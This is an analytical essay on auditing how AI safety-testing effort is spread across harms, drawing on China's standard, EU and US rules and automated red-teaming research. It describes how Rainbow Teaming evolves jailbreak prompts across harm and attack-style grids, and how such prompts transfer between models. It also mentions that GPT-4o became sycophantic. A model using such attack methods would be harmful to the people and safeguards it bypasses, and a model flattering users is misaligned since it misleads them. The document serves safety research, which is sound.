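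China has a national standard with minimums of this kind, the Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), which took effect that November. An appendix, offered for reference, describes a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks. Seventeen of the risks get at least 50 questions each, and the other 14 get at least 20 each. These minimums add up to 1,130 questions, so a company with a bank of 2,000 can distribute the other 870 as it likes. The appendix also calls for monthly updates, which should help with harms whose news coverage has already peaked. It calls for at least 500 questions that a model should not refuse as well.

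However, a minimum number of questions per risk ensures testing only for the risks on the list. Eight of the 31 risks concern content that violates "socialist core values" and nine concern discrimination, but only one covers danger to another person's physical or mental health. The minimum of 20 questions for that risk would have to cover harmful meal plans along with every other threat to health. Emotional dependence isn't on the list, although the standard requires services suitable for minors to let guardians limit minors' use. The English translation's editors also consider it unclear how enforceable the stricter requirements are, because Chinese AI companies compete so fiercely.

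### Searching a grid of harms

Software can look for failures in every category without relying on red teamers to think of them. *Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) arranged prompts in a grid of ten kinds of harm by ten styles of attack, such as role play or misspellings. Each of the 100 cells holds one prompt. In every round, the program picks a prompt from the grid and a different cell to fill, favoring cells whose current prompts work badly. One language model rewrites the prompt to fit the new cell, and the target model answers it. Another model compares this answer with the answer to the cell's current prompt, and the program keeps the prompt that drew the more unsafe answer.

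After 2,000 rounds, about 92 percent of the prompts in the grid got unsafe responses from each of two Llama models. Rewriting prompts from other cells worked better than improving each cell's prompt separately. Red teamers may therefore be able to adapt attacks they developed for a well-known harm to test a neglected one.

Samvelyan and colleagues then trained one of the models on 1,200 of these prompts, paired with safe refusals. The success rate on 300 held-out prompts fell from 92 to 0.3 percent. But when they ran a new search against the retrained model, 39 percent of the new prompts succeeded. A company that tested the retrained model only with prompts from the old search would have thought the problem was almost gone.

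Later versions cover a grid more thoroughly, but someone still has to choose its categories. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2025) trained several specialized attackers and improved coverage by about 28 percent over earlier methods. Its rows are the 14 categories of Llama Guard, which has no category for emotional dependence and puts disordered eating under suicide and self-harm. If each cell holds one prompt, a prompt about suicide may replace one about starvation. *RainbowPlus* (2025) keeps several prompts per cell, which should help, although it also adapted its categories from Llama Guard. *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* (2026) uses no grid and groups prompts by the similarity of their text. That could produce groups that no taxonomy includes, but only if the model judging the responses classifies them as harmful.

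A search also needs a rule for when to stop exploring and pursue the weaknesses already found. *CART* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) begins with a broad sweep of all categories. The program may then draw a random guess at each category's failure rate from the range that the evidence allows, and test the category with the highest guess. Categories with few tests have wide ranges, so the program still picks them sometimes. On every model where the researchers could compare the two, this approach found more failures than rerunning a fixed set of prompts.

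However, the failures the search finds would make poor reference weights. Zhang and colleagues point out that it deliberately concentrates on weak spots, so its failure rates don't measure how often a model fails in ordinary use. What it found also depended on which models did the attacking and judging. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) recommends tracking how varied the attacks are as well as how often they succeed. For an audit, that would mean reporting the number of attempts in each category, including those that found nothing.

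### Building tests from incidents and expert advice

Technical teams can use incidents and professional guidance to identify harms they have overlooked. In *Child Safety in Generative AI*, Kong (2026) combined the two, beginning with five guides to AI's risks for children from the American Psychological Association and two child safety organizations. Kong drew up six categories: education, exploitation, harmful content, mental health, privacy and relationships.

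Kong then searched two incident databases for risks that the expert guides had missed. About 250 entries contained words such as "child" or "students", and 90 of them were relevant, but most of those fitted categories that Kong had already drawn from the guides. According to Kong, this is because reported incidents tend to be extreme cases.

The incidents were more useful for writing the tests. Kong chose education because earlier safety tests had covered it less, and found 13 incidents in which somebody had interacted with an AI. A language model read a description of each and wrote five harmful requests a student might have made, for 65 in total. It also wrote 65 harmless ones. Three versions of Llama Guard caught only 48 to 51 percent of the harmful requests. Llama Guard's categories don't include cheating at school, so the low rate probably has more to do with its list of harms than with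 its ability to recognize them.

Of the 65 harmful requests, 37 were about cheating and only five about academic stress and anxiety, because most of the 13 incidents concerned cheating. The experts had put education on the list, but which educational harms got tests depended largely on the incident databases, which rely heavily on news reports. Kong also told the model to write requests with a clear harmful intention and to leave out benign ones such as "solve this problem", so the tests would miss a student who innocently asks for every answer and learns nothing. Kong acknowledges that educators should take part throughout, particularly in defining what is unsafe.

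To adapt this method for the meal plans, a team could start with clinical guidance on eating disorders and set a minimum for each warning sign it describes. Clinicians could then supply anonymous cases that never reached the press, and a simulated user could act them out over several months of conversation.

Reports from users could also bypass journalists. The Chinese standard requires companies to offer complaint channels and have staff analyze the complaints. Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. According to the law firm BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, they have two days to do so after a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five after a serious cybersecurity breach. Deadlines like these suit sudden harms better than slow ones like those from the meal plans.

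### Publishing the gaps

A company could also publish a list of the harms it hasn't tested. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, propose a standard "safety card" that would include risks the developer had not evaluated or had tested too little. The card is meant for models that anyone can download and adapt, because the next developer needs to know which tests are missing.

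Chae and colleagues searched the documentation of the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face for words related to different risks. They found words related to information security for 288 models, to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers for 256, and to harmful bias for 183. A match shows only that the developer mentioned the risk. In a separate sample of 100 models, *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) found that about 65 percent had something on safety evaluation, though it was often superficial.

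More popular models did not have more thorough documentation. Downloads explained less than 1 percent of the variation in thoroughness, while the developer's identity mattered a good deal. Popularity among developers isn't the same as public attention, but this result suggests that having many users does not by itself lead a company to disclose more. Laws in the EU and California require some disclosure of safety risks, but they apply mainly to models trained with more than 10²⁵ (EU) or 10²⁶ (California) computing operations, so they don't cover many smaller models.

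### What current rules require

None of the main rules and commitments seems to require a company to publish how its safety data is divided among harms. China's standard comes closest because it sets minimum numbers of questions. Under an earlier version, the *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* in AGORA, a collection of AI policy documents, companies submitted safety assessments to the authorities, not the public, when registering a service.

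In the EU, signatories to the Code of Practice use set types of risk to list the large-scale risks a model could pose, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025). Before release, they send the AI Office a report on how they identified, analyzed and reduced those risks. They normally also need independent evaluators. The encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes two exemptions, one for models "similarly safe" to one that already complies and one for companies that can't find a qualified evaluator. In these accounts, the duties cover which risks a company considers but don't set how many tests each risk gets.

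In September 2026, six American companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House on internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. They have since agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31 and to set minimum internal standards by the end of January. None of the dated commitments listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) mentions the coverage of safety data, and the auditors have no deadline to finish.

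People who audit technology companies want the accord to say more about their work. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors, and *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a Federal News Network commentary by another auditor, calls for rules. Both auditors have a commercial interest in a market for accredited audits, but their concern is reasonable because an auditor could accept the company's own list of harms.

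Outsiders also need to know what the government looks for. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the administration to release its framework for reviewing the most advanced models, arguing that the public must be able to oversee the government's review. Without the framework, outsiders cannot tell whether the government and the companies overlook the same harms.

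### Objections to coverage audits

A company can treat a burst of news coverage as a good reason to add a harm to its taxonomy and investigate it, but decide how many tests the harm deserves by other means, which could include asking a representative sample of the public. Public attention can reveal harms that a company hasn't tested for. Users noticed within days that GPT-4o had become sycophantic, although none of OpenAI's release tests measured sycophancy. Some people would also say that the public ought to influence safety work. In a statement quoted by Newsday, OpenAI's Chris Lehane said that safety frameworks should come from democratic institutions, "informed by technical expertise and broad stakeholder input". News coverage doesn't give everyone that input, because editors choose the stories and people whom no newsroom covers have no say.

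Reference weights are value judgments, and experts have no special authority to decide how a death compares with a thousand lost friendships. Dropping the weights wouldn't remove the judgment, because any division of effort implies some set of weights. People don't have to agree on an exact number, though. In the invented example, emotional dependence gets 6 percent of the data. By the best-share rule, this is too little if its reference weight is above about 0.08 and the other harms keep their relative weights. Two people who set the weight at 0.15 and 0.40 can agree that the company should write more tests for emotional dependence, even if they disagree about how many.

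The objection that an audit inherits the gaps in its taxonomy is harder to answer. In interviews for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), one red teamer considered a dataset representative because it had samples from every category of a published taxonomy. By that standard, a dataset can count as representative even if the taxonomy omits a harm. Official guidance can have the same problem. Singapore's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability*, from IMDA, is organized around five risks. The best-share rule doesn't help, because an unlisted harm has no weight and so gets no effort. A company can set aside part of its budget for testers who work without a list and come from outside its usual pool, but they may still miss some harms.

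Companies may also write token tests to fill empty categories. Twenty versions of one easy question would satisfy a minimum of 20. Automated test generation can also produce repetitive tests. When Samvelyan and colleagues turned off a filter that rejected prompts too similar to the ones they were derived from, the success rate rose from 92 to 99 percent, but the prompts became much more alike because the program reused effective ones in many cells. Better reporting won't solve this problem. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), which proposes a common format for test results, warns that a complete report doesn't prove that the testing was thorough. Auditors could write some tests of their own and keep them secret, or count how many distinct failures a company's tests have found.

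Publishing gaps in testing could also help attackers. The risk is greatest for weapons and cyberattacks, where a list of untested methods might save somebody time. It is much lower for emotional dependence or the meal plans, because the person at risk isn't trying to break the model. Secrecy also offers limited protection, because attacks can transfer between models. In the Rainbow Teaming experiments, prompts that the program developed against one model kept about half their success rate against others. One set, developed against a freely available Llama model, got an unsafe response from GPT-4o within four tries 66 percent of the time. Companies could still publish gaps by broad category and give the details of dangerous ones only to auditors and regulators. A clinician could then learn that nobody has tested for harmful diet advice, without the public learning which weapons questions a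 model has never been tested on.
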